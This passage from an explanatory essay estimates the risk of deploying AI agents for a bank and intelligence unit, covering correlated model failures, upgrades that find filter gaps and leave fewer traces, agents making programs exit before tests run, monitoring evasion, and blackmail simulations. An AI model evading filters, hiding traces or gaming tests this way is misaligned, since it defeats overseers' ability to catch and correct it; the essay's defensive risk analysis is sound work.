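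A buyer could measure how much two models' failures overlap as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does, by taking the cases in which at least one model is wrong and calculating the share in which both give the same wrong answer. If each sector's failure counts as a wrong answer, the shared model in the table above would score 2.5 / 7.5, or 33%, and the independent models 0.25 / 9.75, or about 3%. The paper's main finding, given in its title, is that inferred differences in how two models were made predict how much their failures overlap. A buyer who wants independent models should therefore consider how each model was trained as well as who supplies it.

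These studies measure shared wrong answers to test questions, which are different from a shared tendency to deceive. The blackmail simulations are more relevant, since models from five developers misbehaved at high rates in the same situation. A reasonable guess is that faults in models from different companies are partly correlated. For example, if a fault in one model meant a 40% chance of the same fault in the other, both sectors would fail 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1% of the time. Buying from different companies would then remove more than half of the double failures, but leave four times as many as if the faults were independent.

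### Where the product breaks down

The formula is correct as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. In practice, people estimate the terms separately. The developer tests for the disposition, the bank's security staff assess the network filter, and its engineers count how many mistakes the tests catch. That works only if the terms don't affect one another, but a model's training can change several of them at once.

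Suppose the bank upgrades to a more capable version of its agent and changes nothing else. The new version is better at finding gaps in the filter, so the chance that a break-in is possible rises from 10% to 40%. It also leaves fewer traces, so the chance that nobody catches it rises from 50% to 75%. The chance of harm becomes:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.6%

The new risk is six times the old one. Even if the developer had halved the disposition in the new version, the risk would still be three times as high as before. The terms that seemed to belong to the deployment now depend on the weights, and the bank would have no reason to notice, because its filter and staff have not changed.

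The chance of catching a hidden failure can also depend on why the model hides it. The bank's 5% miss rate applies to an agent that is not trying to defeat the tests. An agent that has learned to make programs exit before their tests run might get past them half the time. The bank's expected harm from hidden failures would then rise from $20,000 to $200,000.

Part of what looks like a fixed disposition also depends on the deployment. Huang and colleagues tested three Qwen models with and without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Extended reasoning raised the models' scores for misaligned motive by 18% to 33% and generally made them more capable. An operator can turn this setting on or off without retraining the model.

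More capable models need not become harder to control in every respect. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often, and the group attributes the gap mainly to monitoring evasion. Across all the models, the average score was 0.71 for situational awareness, which includes spotting a monitor, but only 0.21 for sabotage. Many models can apparently recognise oversight without doing much to undermine it. Training may be able to keep it that way, in which case the bank's monitoring would again depend on what the developer did.

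Some barriers depend on the weights much less than others. The unit's isolation, for example, would stop a cleverer assistant from breaking into a bank almost as well as it stops the present one. A filter that relies on the agent not finding a gap, or a reviewer who relies on its explanations, gives much less assurance after an upgrade. If an organisation can't estimate how much more capable the next version will be, it has good reason to prefer barriers like isolation, provided people don't weaken or remove them, even when the two kinds look equally safe in today's numbers.

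All estimates therefore need to be redone for a new model, even those for filters and reviewers that have not changed. The Pentagon's policy is to keep several competing models up to date, so this has to happen often. Yet industry participants say that approval for classified networks now takes less than three months, down from 18 months or more, according to PYMNTS. Faster approval gets a repaired model to the intelligence unit sooner, but leaves less time to find out whether the barriers that contained the old model will contain the new one.
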